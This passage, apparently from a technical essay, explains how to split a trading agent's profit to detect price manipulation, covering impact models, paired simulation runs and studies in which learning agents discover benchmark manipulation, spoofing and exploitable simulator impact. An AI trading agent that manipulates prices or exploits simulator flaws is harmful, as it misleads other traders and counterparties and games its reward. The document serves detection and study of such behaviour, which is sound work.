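A trade often moves the mid price, so a developer must choose whether to compare the trade's price with the mid price just before the trade or just after it. The choice never changes the total profit, but it can change the sign of own-impact profit.

Mani breaks even if each of his sales lowers the quotes by the full ten cents. In that case, with the mid price taken before each trade, his purchases contribute −$4,500 to own-impact profit and his sales contribute +$5,500, so own-impact profit is +$1,000 and liquidity profit is −$1,000. With the mid price taken after each trade, the contributions are −$5,500 and +$4,500, so own-impact profit is −$1,000 and liquidity profit is +$1,000, as if Mani had been supplying liquidity, although he paid the spread on every trade.

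| Own-impact profit | Mid price before trade | Halfway | Mid price after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mani, sales move quotes by $0.10 | +$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Mani, sales move quotes by $0.05 | +$3,250 | +$2,500 | +$1,750 |

So the sign of own-impact profit means little until the developer chooses a convention. When the price response is symmetric, the convention alone determines whether Mani appears to gain or lose. With the lopsided response, own-impact profit is positive whichever convention the developer uses, which is better evidence that Mani profits from moving the price.

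Kyle's insider is a special case, because the market makers set one price after seeing the orders and there is no quoted mid price beforehand. The −$1,000 in the table of four traders therefore uses the price after impact. If we used p₀ instead, the insider would have a liquidity loss of $1,000 and no own-impact loss.

In an order book, the mid price before the trade is the natural choice because the agent can see it when deciding, and it doesn't depend on how long one waits for other traders to react. Tsaknaki and colleagues also price trades relative to the mid price before impact. The figures below follow this convention. It makes own-impact profit slightly positive even for harmless round trips, so a developer should check the halfway figure before concluding that an agent has manipulated anything.

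### When moving the price cannot pay

Under some kinds of price impact, a trader without information cannot make money on average from a round trip. The simplest kind is linear permanent impact, in which each share bought permanently raises the mid price by λ and each share sold permanently lowers it by λ.

The proof is short. Let q be the agent's holding just before a trade. The displacement at that moment is λq, because the agent's past purchases and sales have cancelled out except for what it still holds. If it now buys x shares, the square of its holding changes by

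(q + x)² − q² = 2qx + x²

Add this up over the whole round trip. The left-hand side comes to zero, because the agent starts and ends with no holding, so Σqx = −½Σx². Own-impact profit is therefore

−λΣqx = (λ/2)Σx²

For Mani with equal steps, λ is $0.0001 and there are twenty trades of 1,000 shares, which gives the $1,000 in the table.

This is positive, but the agent also pays to trade. If every trade executes at a price worse than the mid price by at least λ/2 times the number of shares, liquidity profit is at most −(λ/2)Σx², and the two parts together can't be positive. An agent without information earns nothing from m₀ on average, so its total expected profit is zero or negative.

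In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl proved a general version of this result. They define price manipulation as a round trip with positive expected profit, so the term covers both legal and illegal strategies. Their condition is that a trade's immediate effect on the price the trader pays must be at least half its permanent effect on later prices. With equal steps, Mani is exactly at the boundary, because he pays five cents above the mid price and raises it by ten. If the spread were eight cents instead of ten, he would make $200 even though his price impact would still be linear and symmetric.

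The problem shrinks if the agent splits its orders. Forty trades of 500 shares would give an own-impact profit of $500 instead of $1,000, and this profit goes to zero as the trades become very small. *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (Gatheral, 2010) uses a model of continuous trading, where the choice between the mid price before and after a trade disappears.

Huberman and Stanzl also proved a converse. If permanent impact doesn't change over time and the agent can trade often enough, any departure from linearity allows a profitable round trip. For a lopsided response, their proof uses Mani's strategy of buying the same amount for m periods and selling it for m periods. With Mani's numbers, their formula for the expected profit comes to

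$25m² − $25m

which is zero for one day each way, $2,250 for ten and $9,500 for twenty. The gain from the lopsided response grows with the square of the number of days, so it eventually exceeds any cost that grows in proportion to the number of trades.

Linear price impact is also not enough to rule out profitable manipulation if the impact varies over time. Huberman and Stanzl describe an asset that starts at $10 and rises by $1 for each share bought in the first two periods, but doesn't respond to trades in the third. A trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12 and makes $1. Trading around an earnings announcement can be profitable for the same reason.

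Huberman and Stanzl also showed that an uninformed trader can't make money in Kyle's model by pretending to be informed, because λ doesn't fall fast enough over the trading day to make the round trip profitable. The economist Fischer Black had suggested in 1995 that such a trader could.

Permanent impact can be nonlinear without allowing manipulation if it depends on how much the agent has already traded. Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, proposed a model in which each further share moves the price less than the previous one, and selling moves the price back down the same curve. The displacement then depends only on the agent's current holding, not on how it got there. A round trip therefore leaves no displacement, and in continuous trading its own-impact profit is exactly zero. Guéant attributes the curve to other traders noticing a large order in progress and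 offering more shares in response. But they can't see the agent's holding, so the price would retrace its path only if they recognised both the agent's purchases and its sales.

### Buying slowly and selling fast

In many models, each trade's effect on the price depends only on that trade's size, and large trades move the price less per share than small ones. Economists call this concave impact. It lets an agent make money even if purchases and sales have equally strong effects.

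Suppose price impact grows with the square root of trade size, so that a trade of one share moves the mid price by one cent and a trade of four shares moves it by two. An agent buys four shares one at a time, raising the mid price by four cents, then sells all four at once, lowering it by two. If each trade takes place halfway between the old and new mid prices, the agent buys at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cents above the starting mid price and sells all four shares at three cents above it. Relative to the starting price, the agent pays an extra eight cents in total and receives an extra twelve, for a profit of four cents. With linear impact, the sale would have lowered the price by four cents, and the agent would have broken even.

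Tsaknaki and colleagues use a model of this kind. A trade of x shares executes at the current mid price plus κx, then permanently moves the mid price by θ|x|^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale. Random news also moves the price at every step. They set δ to 0.1, θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003, and give the trader 21 steps. With this δ, selling six times as many shares moves the price only about 1.2 times as far.

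They first look for the best plan that buys at one constant speed and then sells at another. If it buys α per step for n steps, its expected profit has the form

Aα^1.1 − Bα²

where A and B depend on n. The first term is own-impact profit and the second is the cost of trading away from the mid price. For small α the first term is always larger, provided A is positive, so this kind of trading cost can never remove the opportunity by itself.

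Under their formula, the best plan buys about 0.184 per step for 18 steps and then sells about 1.10 per step for three. (The units are arbitrary, so 0.184 could stand for 184 shares.) For this plan, A is about 0.0149 and B is 0.0378. The purchases raise the mid price by about 0.0015 in total, and the sales lower it by only about 0.0003.

| Part of expected profit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Information profit | 0 |
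| Liquidity profit | −0.00127 |
| Own-impact profit | +0.00232 |
| Total | +0.00104 |

The total differs from the sum of the rounded parts in the last digit. Own-impact profit is still positive, at about 0.0017, using the mid price after each trade, so this positive result doesn't depend on the marking convention. Plans that vary their speed can do better. Using a numerical search from 500 random starting points, Tsaknaki and colleagues found one that averaged 0.0023 over 1,000 simulated low-volatility runs, compared with 0.0013 for the two-speed plan.

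News makes these profits hard to detect from cash alone. With a volatility based on Microsoft's shares, the two-speed plan's cash profit had a standard deviation of about 0.144 across the 1,000 runs, well over a hundred times its expected profit. A developer looking only at cash would need roughly 80,000 round trips to distinguish that expected profit from zero with reasonable confidence. But the news moves m₀, so all of this variation counts as information profit. Since the plan is fixed in advance, its own-impact profit is 0.00232 in every run, and a developer who knows the undisturbed price could detect it from a single run.

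### How realistic is the concave model?

There is good evidence that impact is concave. Hey, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact*, studied ten years of corn futures orders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management. Models with square-root impact explained only about 5% of the variation in prices, but this was about twice as much as linear models explained. Impact also faded over time, both in the corn data and in 197 large US stocks.

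The model of Tsaknaki and colleagues is therefore an extreme case, because its impact never fades and its exponent δ is 0.1, whereas under the square-root law it is near 0.5. With δ set to 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns about 0.00006, roughly a nineteenth as much.

The model also has no bid-ask spread. A spread costs the same per share however slowly the agent trades, so it removes the profit that the κ term leaves in very small trades. By the same algebra, a half-spread of about 0.0003 (three times θ) would remove the profit from every plan that buys at one speed and then sells at another, even with δ at 0.1.

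Fading impact doesn't necessarily remove the opportunity. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (Lee, 2026) studies impact that fades as a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Lee proved that if the impact before fading is a concave function of trading speed, a profitable round trip exists at every rate of decay. Hey and colleagues had proved a related result for a different class of decay, but Lee points out that the sequence of trades in their proof doesn't end with a zero holding. Neither a spread nor a cost that grows with the square of trading speed can remove the opportunity alone, but a large enough combination of the two can.

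Swapping the order of the two operations reverses the result. Lee proved that no round trip makes money on average when the effects of past trades first add up and fade, and the square root then applies to the accumulated total. An earlier model, from *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014), also has nonlinear impact but no profitable round trips.

So evidence that large orders move prices less per share doesn't establish that anyone can exploit this in a real market. A developer can also create the opportunity by accident, by fitting a concave curve to real orders and building a simulator that applies it to each trade separately. Manipulation is profitable in that simulator, and an agent trained there may learn to exploit a feature that the real market doesn't have.

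## Estimating the split in simulations and in real markets

An agent's trading records supply everything in the split except the undisturbed price, which is easiest to find in a simulator.

### Running the same market twice

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) measured the impact of a single large order in a simulated market of 100 simple background traders. Each one chose at random whether to buy or sell and set a price from a noisy estimate of the asset's value. The researchers ran every session twice from the same random seed, the number that fixes all of a simulation's random draws. In one run, an experimental trader bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price. In the control run, the same trader was present but didn't place the order. The researchers took the difference in mid price between the two runs at each moment as the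 order's impact and averaged it over 100 pairs of runs.

A developer can split a trading agent's profit in the same way:

1. Hold the agent's policy fixed and choose a seed.
2. Run an episode and record the mid price and all of the agent's trades.
3. Run the episode again from the same seed, but block the agent's orders.
4. Subtract one mid price from the other to get the displacement at each trade, then calculate the three parts of the profit.
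5. Repeat with many seeds and average the results.

Suppose a pair of runs produces these figures:

| Trade | Mid price without the agent's orders | Mid price with them | Displacement | Trade price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $0.00 | $20.02 |
| Buy 1,000 | $20.03 | $20.06 | $0.03 | $20.08 |
| Sell 2,000 | $20.05 | $20.11 | $0.06 | $20.09 |

The agent makes $80 in cash. Information profit is $70, liquidity profit is −$80 and own-impact profit is $90. These figures use the mid price before each trade, which overstates own-impact profit, so the developer should also record the displacement after each trade. If the final sale leaves the price four cents above its level in the control run, own-impact profit is $40 when calculated halfway between the mid prices before and after each trade. It is still positive because the purchases moved the price more than the sale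 did.

In the simulations that Balch and colleagues ran, the price never returned to its level in the control run. One reason they give is that trading with the experimental trader changed the background traders' holdings, and so changed how much they would pay for more shares. The price difference between the two runs therefore includes the effect of other traders' reactions as well as the effect of the shares that the experimental trader's order removed from the book.

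*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) uses a different control run, in which the spoofing agent trades in an "honest" mode without its manipulative orders. This isolates the effect of those orders, whereas blocking all the agent's orders measures their combined effect. But the developer has to know in advance which orders are manipulative, and a learned policy's orders aren't labeled that way.

### Keeping the two runs aligned

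Reusing the seed isn't enough to make two runs comparable, because in many simulators every participant draws random numbers from the same fixed sequence. If the agent draws one extra number, everyone who draws after it gets a different number than in the other run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic and a placebo vaccine. Checking whether the vaccine worked uses a random number for each recipient, so later infections change even though the vaccine does nothing.

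*ABIDES*, the market simulator released by Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), gives each trader a separate random number generator, so the agent's draws can't disturb anyone else's. However, a background trader that reacts to a changed price by placing one more order may use an extra number and put its own later draws out of step. Buffalo and colleagues avoid this by tying each random number to a particular event, such as the size of trader 17's order at 10:04, so that the event gets the same number in both runs. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that aligning the draws in disease models could cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

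A developer can test the alignment with a placebo agent that reads the order book and draws random numbers but never trades. If the mid price differs at all between the runs with and without this agent, the simulator has a fault. Identical prices don't prove that the runs will stay aligned when an agent does trade.

Even with perfectly aligned draws, the runs can diverge because markets amplify small differences. An order that just misses a trade in one run may be filled in the other, which changes two traders' holdings and then their next orders. These changes can compound until the two price paths have little in common.

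This divergence adds noise and can also make an honest agent look like a manipulator. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that background traders are about to buy. It buys 1,000 shares first and sells them ten cents higher, earning $100 before costs. If the runs are aligned, the price also rises by ten cents in the control run, and the $100 is information profit. If they have diverged, the background traders in the control run are doing something else at that moment, and the price there is as likely to fall as to rise. Information profit is then zero on average, and the $100 appears as own-impact profit.

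Short episodes limit the problem. Background traders that follow fixed rules also limit it, because they differ between the runs only in what they have seen and what they hold. If they learn during the runs, a small early difference changes what they learn, and by the end the traders in the two runs follow different policies. A developer can still use background traders that learned their strategies earlier, provided they stop learning before the paired runs begin.

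### How many episodes it takes

A developer looking only at cash needs roughly 80,000 round trips to detect the two-speed plan in the model that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied, and the usual test for whether an average differs from zero shows why. The test divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. The result is called a t-statistic, and researchers commonly look for a value of at least 2. With an expected profit of 0.00104 and a standard deviation of 0.144, reaching 2 takes

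(2 × 0.144 / 0.00104)² ≈ 77,000 episodes

Even then, the developer would succeed only about half the time, because the t-statistic varies from sample to sample and would fall below 2 the rest of the time.

Paired runs can remove most of this noise. For each episode, the developer subtracts what the agent's trades would have earned at the control run's mid prices from what they actually earned. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If both amounts have a standard deviation of 0.144 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.144² × (1 − ρ). The number of pairs needed for a t-statistic of 2 therefore depends on how closely the runs match:

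| Correlation between the runs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 153,000 |
| 0.5 | 77,000 |
| 0.9 | 15,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,500 |
| 0.999 | 150 |

Each pair takes two runs, so pairing saves computing time only if the correlation between the two runs is above 0.75. If the runs are badly aligned, the developer would do better to look at cash profit alone.

### Measuring price accuracy and liquidity

Kyle and Viswanathan's two-part test requires a second comparison, of market quality with and without the agent. A natural measure of price accuracy is the mean squared pricing error, the average squared gap between the mid price and the asset's underlying value. The developer needs a simulator that generates this value, such as the one in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* by Gu, Wang and colleagues, where the value moves randomly but tends to return to a long-run average.

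This comparison distinguishes Mani from the analyst, even though they make identical purchases. Suppose the share is worth $10.05 in Mani's market and $10.825 in the analyst's. Over the ten days of buying, Mani's purchases raise the mean squared error from zero to 0.285, a typical error of 53 cents. The analyst's purchases lower it from 0.60 to 0.19, and the typical error falls from 78 cents to 43.

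An average over time can miss a brief distortion at an important moment. If a trader moves the price by 30 cents for only the last minute of a 390-minute trading day, the root-mean-square error for the day is about 1.5 cents. A developer whose agent holds contracts tied to the closing price should measure the error at the close separately.

The obvious measures of liquidity are the spread and the depth, which is the number of shares on offer near the best price. A scheme like Mani's eventually widens spreads, but paired runs with fixed background traders don't show this, so the developer has to let the traders adapt to measure the effect.

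Empirical game-theoretic analysis is one way to do this. The researcher chooses a set of strategies that background traders may use, simulates many mixtures of them, and records what each strategy earns on average. The researcher uses these results to look for an approximate equilibrium, a mixture in which no trader would gain by switching, then adds the manipulator and finds the new equilibrium.

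*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated markets with and without a spoofer, using two families of trading strategy. One ignores the order book, so spoofing can't mislead it. The other uses the order book to predict prices, and it was the better choice in a range of markets without spoofing. Wang and colleagues first added a spoofer to markets where traders had reached equilibrium without one, and the spoofer could push the price in the direction it wanted. Once the traders could adapt, fewer of them relied on the order book, but some still did, so spoofing continued to work. The total gains from trading were lower than in a market without a spoofer.

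Traders in this kind of analysis can adapt only by choosing from the menu, so the analysis can detect wider spreads only if the menu includes liquidity suppliers with different spreads. In Mani's market, spreads of ten and twelve cents would be enough. Without him, suppliers who quote twelve cents lose their customers to those who quote ten. If he returns every month, suppliers who quote ten cents lose money, and the equilibrium spread rises to twelve cents, so the harm to liquidity is two cents.

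Gu and colleagues also varied the market maker's quotes, using nine combinations of spread and spacing between orders, and averaged their results over 40,000 simulations. They found that spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets. Because they set the quotes themselves, their experiment doesn't measure how spoofing affects liquidity.

Background traders should adapt only in this comparison. When splitting the profit, the developer should use the same background traders in both runs. Otherwise, the displacement would also include the effect of replacing them.

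In a real market, a firm can measure pricing accuracy only indirectly. *Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2020) derives a practical measure of liquidity and uses models of adverse selection to connect it to pricing accuracy. A firm could use this connection to estimate accuracy from liquidity, but the estimate wouldn't provide the independent evidence of two harms that the two-part test requires.

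### Ordinary accounts of trading revenue

Economists have standard ways to divide trading revenue using only recorded prices. For a purchase, the effective half-spread is the trade price minus the mid price at the time of the trade. The price impact is how much the mid price rises over a chosen interval after the trade, such as five minutes. Subtracting the price impact from the effective half-spread gives the realised half-spread, which is what the liquidity supplier keeps once the price has moved.

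On his first day, Mani buys at $10.10 when the mid price is $10.05, and by the next day the mid price is $10.15. The effective half-spread is five cents, the price impact is ten cents and the realised half-spread is minus five cents, so the supplier loses money. The analyst's first purchase gives the same figures. "Price impact" here means any movement in the mid price after the trade, whether or not the trade caused it.

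In 2013 Albert Menkveld used a different division for a large high-frequency trader. He split its profit into what it earned from the spread and its positioning profit, which is the gain or loss on its holdings as the mid price moved. The trader made money on the spread and lost some of it on its holdings. This division shows how much a liquidity supplier loses to adverse selection. But positioning profit is calculated from the actual mid price, so it equals information profit plus own-impact profit.

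For Mani, this comes to $0 + $3,250. For the analyst, it is $7,750 − $4,500, which is also $3,250. Both lost $1,000 on the spread, so Menkveld's method gives them identical accounts.

### Replayed and generated order books

Many firms test strategies by replaying a historical order book and letting the new strategy trade against it. But the historical orders arrive regardless of what the strategy does. When Balch and colleagues placed large orders in a replayed market, the mid price jumped and then drifted back towards its historical path.

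A replay therefore understates what an honest, informed trader loses by moving the price, and it omits most of what a manipulator gains. In a replay, Mani would buy 1,000 shares, watch the price fall back overnight, and lose the spread. A firm that tested his strategy only this way would conclude that it was harmless and unprofitable.

Newer simulators are designed to generate realistic orders that also respond to the agent. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) starts from a model in which orders arrive at rates that depend on how many shares are waiting in the book. It adds a feedback mechanism that makes the price rise less and less steeply during a large purchase and then fall partway back, as it does in real markets.

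Other simulators use neural networks trained to predict the next message in an order book, much as language models predict the next word. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of these networks respond realistically to a large order. They inserted 100 small purchases or sales into simulated trading in five US stocks. They also repeated each run from the same seed, filling the orders but giving the network no information about them. This "blind" run captures the mechanical effect of removing shares from the book, so comparing it with the ordinary run isolates the simulated traders' reaction.

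All five networks reacted, and the price moved at least three times as far as in the blind runs. But for shares in the chipmaker AMD, the impact was roughly four to seventeen times what studies of real markets have found. In real markets, the impact also falls to about two-thirds of its peak soon after a large order ends, but the researchers found no credible sign of this in any of the networks. They suspect the networks' memory is too short. Some were trained on stretches of 500 messages, while a large order in AMD spans about 40,000.

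Paired runs in such a simulator would accurately measure how far the agent moves the simulated price, but they would greatly exaggerate its effect on the real price. A simulator that is realistic in other ways can still get this impact wrong. Nigmatulin and colleagues found that the networks whose messages best resembled real data didn't consistently have the most realistic impact.

### Estimating price impact from real trades

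The alternative is to fit an impact model to the firm's own trades and use it to calculate the displacement. This takes a lot of data. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested it in their simulated market, where permanent impact grows with trade size raised to the power of 0.1. They generated purchases of various sizes, each spread evenly over 21 steps, and estimated the exponent from the resulting prices. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

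| Volatility per step | From 500 orders | From 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 (based on Microsoft's shares) | 0.99 (1.88) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| 0.0030 | 0.79 (0.94) | 0.48 (0.22) |
| 0.0020 | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.15 (0.10) |

An exponent of 1 would mean that impact is linear and no profitable manipulation exists in this model. With realistic volatility, 500 orders give an estimate of almost exactly 1 when the true exponent is 0.1. With 5,000 orders the estimate is closer to 0.1, but 1 is still well within two standard errors of it. So we can't tell from these data whether profitable manipulation is possible.

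If the standard error keeps shrinking with the square root of the number of orders, separating an exponent of 0.1 from 1 by two standard errors would take about 9,000 orders. Separating 1 from 0.5, which is closer to what studies of real markets find, would take about 30,000. These orders were also all purchases, so adding more of them would not show whether sales move the price less than purchases do, the asymmetry Mani relies on.

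Someone who plans a manipulation from poor estimates is likely to lose money. At the highest volatility, plans based on 500 orders lost an average of 0.59 per round trip. But a learning agent doesn't need to estimate the exponent. At the middle volatility, plans based on 500 orders still lost money on average, but an agent trained on 500 episodes made a small, statistically significant profit. An agent may therefore learn to manipulate from less data than its developer would need to show that manipulation is possible.

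Real trades are also harder to analyse because firms don't trade at random. If a firm buys when the price is about to rise anyway, a simple regression attributes some of that rise to the purchases. The firm can reduce this bias by randomising the timing or size of some orders, at some cost in profit.

Another check is to run the method on artificial data where the right answer is known. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) provides a generator for such data that labels each small trade with the large order it belongs to. Nigmatulin and colleagues ran a similar check by planting known impact curves in replayed data. They also found that running more simulations did not make up for having too few days of data. With fewer than five trading days, their confidence intervals often looked precise but contained the full-sample estimate only 40%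 to 68% of the time.

Once a firm has a model, it can reconstruct what the market might have done without the agent. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this while keeping as much as possible of what actually happened. Suppose a trader cancelled an order when the model's estimated cancellation rate was ten a second. If the rate would have been eight a second without the agent, the reconstruction keeps that cancellation with a probability of 80%. If the rate would have been twelve, it keeps the cancellation and adds others at a rate of two a second. Repeating the reconstruction many times gives a range of possible prices without the agent, and so a range for each part of the profit.

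The range is only as reliable as the model. In the version Leclère and colleagues use, the agent's orders affect other traders' limit orders and cancellations but not their market orders, so the model would miss a manipulator who triggers other traders' stop-loss orders.

The choice of model can determine whether profit looks manipulative. Suppose a firm assumes that Mani's sales lower the price by ten cents a day, as much as his purchases raised it. The price actually falls by only five cents a day, so the firm infers that it would have risen by five cents a day without his sales. Using the mid price before each trade, the firm would calculate an own-impact profit of $1,000, a liquidity profit of −$1,000 and an information profit of $2,250. The first two cancel out, so all of Mani's gains would look like the result of good forecasting.

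A firm can guard against this by calculating the split under every impact model that fits its data reasonably well. If both the symmetric and the lopsided model fit, Mani's own-impact profit at the halfway price could be anything from $0 to $2,500, and the firm needs more data on sales before it can clear him.

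## How trading agents in experiments made their money

Researchers have trained agents in simulated markets to see whether they end up manipulating prices. None of the experiments below reports the three-part split, but most describe the market and the reward in enough detail to work out which of the three parts the profit belongs to.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

The clearest cases involve an external holding. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman simulated a market for one security with ten background traders and one manipulator. In each session of 10,000 steps, each trader arrives at random about 50 times on average and offers to buy or sell one unit each time. The security's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and each trader has private reasons for wanting to hold more or less of it.

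At the end of the session, the program calculates a benchmark, which is the average price of all the units traded. The manipulator receives 40 times the benchmark on top of its trading profit. (In half of the settings it receives minus 40 times the benchmark, so it wants a low one.)

This manipulator didn't learn. It set prices by the same rule as the background traders, then shifted them by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its external holding. Shearer and colleagues let it choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Using empirical game-theoretic analysis, they found an equilibrium in every market setting where the manipulator chose 2,500, or 2.5% of the average underlying value.

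The manipulator lost money in the market by shifting its prices, but it gained more on the benchmark than it lost. The background traders gained as a group because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit is worth 100 to the manipulator and 102 to its current owner, and the manipulator buys it for 103. The manipulator loses 3 on the trade, the owner gains 1, and the purchase raises the benchmark by 0.1.

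| | Gain in the market | Gain on the benchmark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Seller | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Other party to the benchmark contract | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Everyone | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The overall loss is 2 because the unit went to someone who values it less. In the simulations, the traders' combined gains in the market also fell when the manipulator was active, and the outsiders on the other side of the benchmark contract lost the most.

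Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning. They reported that these manipulators again lost money in the market but gained more than that on the benchmark, and that the other traders again benefited on net.

It isn't surprising that an agent can learn this. Suppose buying x units raises the benchmark by λx and causes a trading loss of cx². With an external holding of h, the agent's profit is

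hλx − cx²

which is positive for any small enough purchase. It is largest at x = hλ/(2c), where the trading loss is exactly half the gain on the benchmark. The agent earns a reward for its first small push in the right direction and a bigger one for pushing harder, up to the best size. A bid-ask spread prevents this only if the half-spreads paid on each unit cost more than hλ. For the trader with the private contract on 100,000 shares, hλ was $10 a share and the half-spreads came to ten cents.

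The manipulator's gain on the benchmark is own-impact profit in the split. Shearer and colleagues came close to measuring it by comparing equilibria with and without manipulation. But their manipulator still traded in the market without manipulation, at unshifted prices, so the comparison isolates the effect of the price shift, not of all the manipulator's orders. The background traders could also change strategy between the two equilibria. The manipulator's loss in the market combines liquidity profit and own-impact profit on the units it traded, and their results don't separate the two.

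Their results also bear on the two-part test. Fox and colleagues argued that liquidity suppliers have no reason to widen their spreads against a trader who loses money to them, and the background traders in this market did profit from the manipulator. A developer who waited for signs of harm to those traders would instead find them better off.

### A market maker that discovers spoofing

Unlike an agent with a benchmark holding, a market maker has no obvious motive to move the price. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early study of whether a market maker would learn to spoof, modelled spoofing and pinging (sending small orders to find out what other traders are about to do). As Tsaknaki and colleagues point out, the researchers defined the honest and manipulative actions in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would discover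 manipulation by itself. The agent learned only when each action was profitable, given trading costs, penalties and liquidity.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, left out the spoofing action. Their market maker can place ordinary limit orders at the best bid and the best offer. It maximises expected wealth minus a penalty for holding too many shares or owing too many, and it bases each decision on its current holding and the tilt of the order book. The tilt is

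(shares at the best bid − shares at the best offer) / (total shares at both)

They call the book buy-heavy when this is above one third, which means there are more than twice as many shares at the bid as at the offer. It is sell-heavy in the opposite case and neutral in between.

Suppose there are 300 shares on each side of the order book and the market maker wants to sell some of its holding. It places an order to buy 900 shares, which raises the tilt from zero to 0.6. Other traders see more buy orders than sell orders, expect the price to rise and start buying. At the next step, the market maker offers its own shares for sale, and one of these traders buys them. Each order is an ordinary limit order, but Cartea and colleagues count the sequence as spoofing.

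The strategy relies on traders reacting to the tilt. Cartea and colleagues looked at Nasdaq trading in April 2023 and found that market orders to sell arrive more often when the book is sell-heavy. Multiplying their arrival rates by their average order sizes gives the number of shares sold:

| Market orders to sell | Sell-heavy book | Neutral | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, orders per second | 0.606 | 0.179 | 0.058 |
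| Apple, shares per second | 39 | 18 | 8 |
| Microsoft, orders per second | 0.475 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
| Microsoft, shares per second | 10 | 16 | 20 |

For Microsoft and Tesla, fewer shares are sold when the book is sell-heavy, because orders are much smaller then. This conflicts with the article's remark that the net effect is more selling in a sell-heavy book. The conflict may not matter much for the strategy, which depends on how likely a limit order is to trade. Cartea and colleagues found that a limit order to buy was most likely to trade in a sell-heavy book, where fewer shares are waiting at the bid.

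This result comes from working out the best strategy mathematically, not from training a particular algorithm, so it applies to any algorithm good enough to find that strategy. If a large order can tilt the order book and the market meets certain conditions, there is a range of inventory penalties for which the best strategy includes spoofing. All the Nasdaq stocks examined had such a range. The range also exists when a large order tilts the book only some of the time, provided it does so often enough.

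The market maker spoofs more often when the penalty for extra holdings is smaller, because the large order might trade. In the example, that could leave it with another 900 shares when it was trying to sell.

The range of penalties also shrinks as the bid-ask spread narrows and disappears when the spread is zero. With no spread, the market maker can sell unwanted shares at no cost with a market order, so it gains nothing by attracting buyers to its limit order.

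Sometimes the market maker gains when the large order trades. It buys at the bid, then sells quickly at the offer while the book is still tilted. This doesn't fit well with the usual definition of spoofing, in which the trader intends to cancel the order before it trades.

Judging by how the strategy works, this profit is all liquidity profit, though Cartea and colleagues didn't measure the split. Suppose the quotes stay at $10.00 and $10.10. The market maker buys 100 shares at the bid and sells them at the offer, making $10, all of it liquidity profit. If the large order raises the chance of selling at each step from 20% to 50%, the average wait falls from five steps to two. The market maker then completes more round trips a day, but each looks exactly like honest market making. The spoofer in the earlier example had $40 of own-impact profit because its fake orders moved the quotes. Here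 the fake orders change only how soon the agent trades, so its own-impact profit is zero.

Cartea and colleagues also considered two market makers that use learning algorithms. If the two train while trading in the same market, they learn to coordinate. For instance, one sells to the buyers attracted by the other's large order. If they train separately beforehand, they may coordinate or interfere with each other, depending on what they hold at the start.

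### An agent that learns profitable round trips

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent to trade in their concave-impact market, where buying slowly and selling fast makes money. The agent has no external holding and no order book to manipulate. Their method, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses two neural networks. The first chooses how much to trade, and the second estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the first network towards trades for which the second estimates a high reward.

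The agent trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps. It chose the first 20 trades in each episode, and the last trade closed any remaining position. Early in training, it alternated between buying and selling. By the end, it bought at each of the first 20 steps, so the closing trade sold everything at once.

Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 new episodes against four other methods. Two of these, the best two-speed plan and a plan from a numerical search, used the true impact parameters. The other two estimated the parameters, one from 500 simulated orders and the other from 5,000, and searched for the best plan given those estimates. The researchers repeated these two methods 100 times because the results depend heavily on which orders go into the estimate.

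The table gives average cash profit per round trip. The figure in brackets is the t-statistic or, for the methods that estimate the parameters, the share of repetitions in which average profit differed significantly from zero.

| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan, true parameters | 0.0032 (0.70) | 0.0014 (1.75) | 0.0013 (2.39) |
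| Numerical search, true parameters | 0.0048 (0.54) | 0.0025 (1.58) | 0.0023 (2.22) |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −0.5942 (46%) | −0.2562 (34%) | −0.1071 (54%) |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | −0.4082 (33%) | 0.0001 (5%) | 0.0013 (36%) |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 0.0011 (0.83) | 0.0005 (2.34) | 0.0005 (3.26) |

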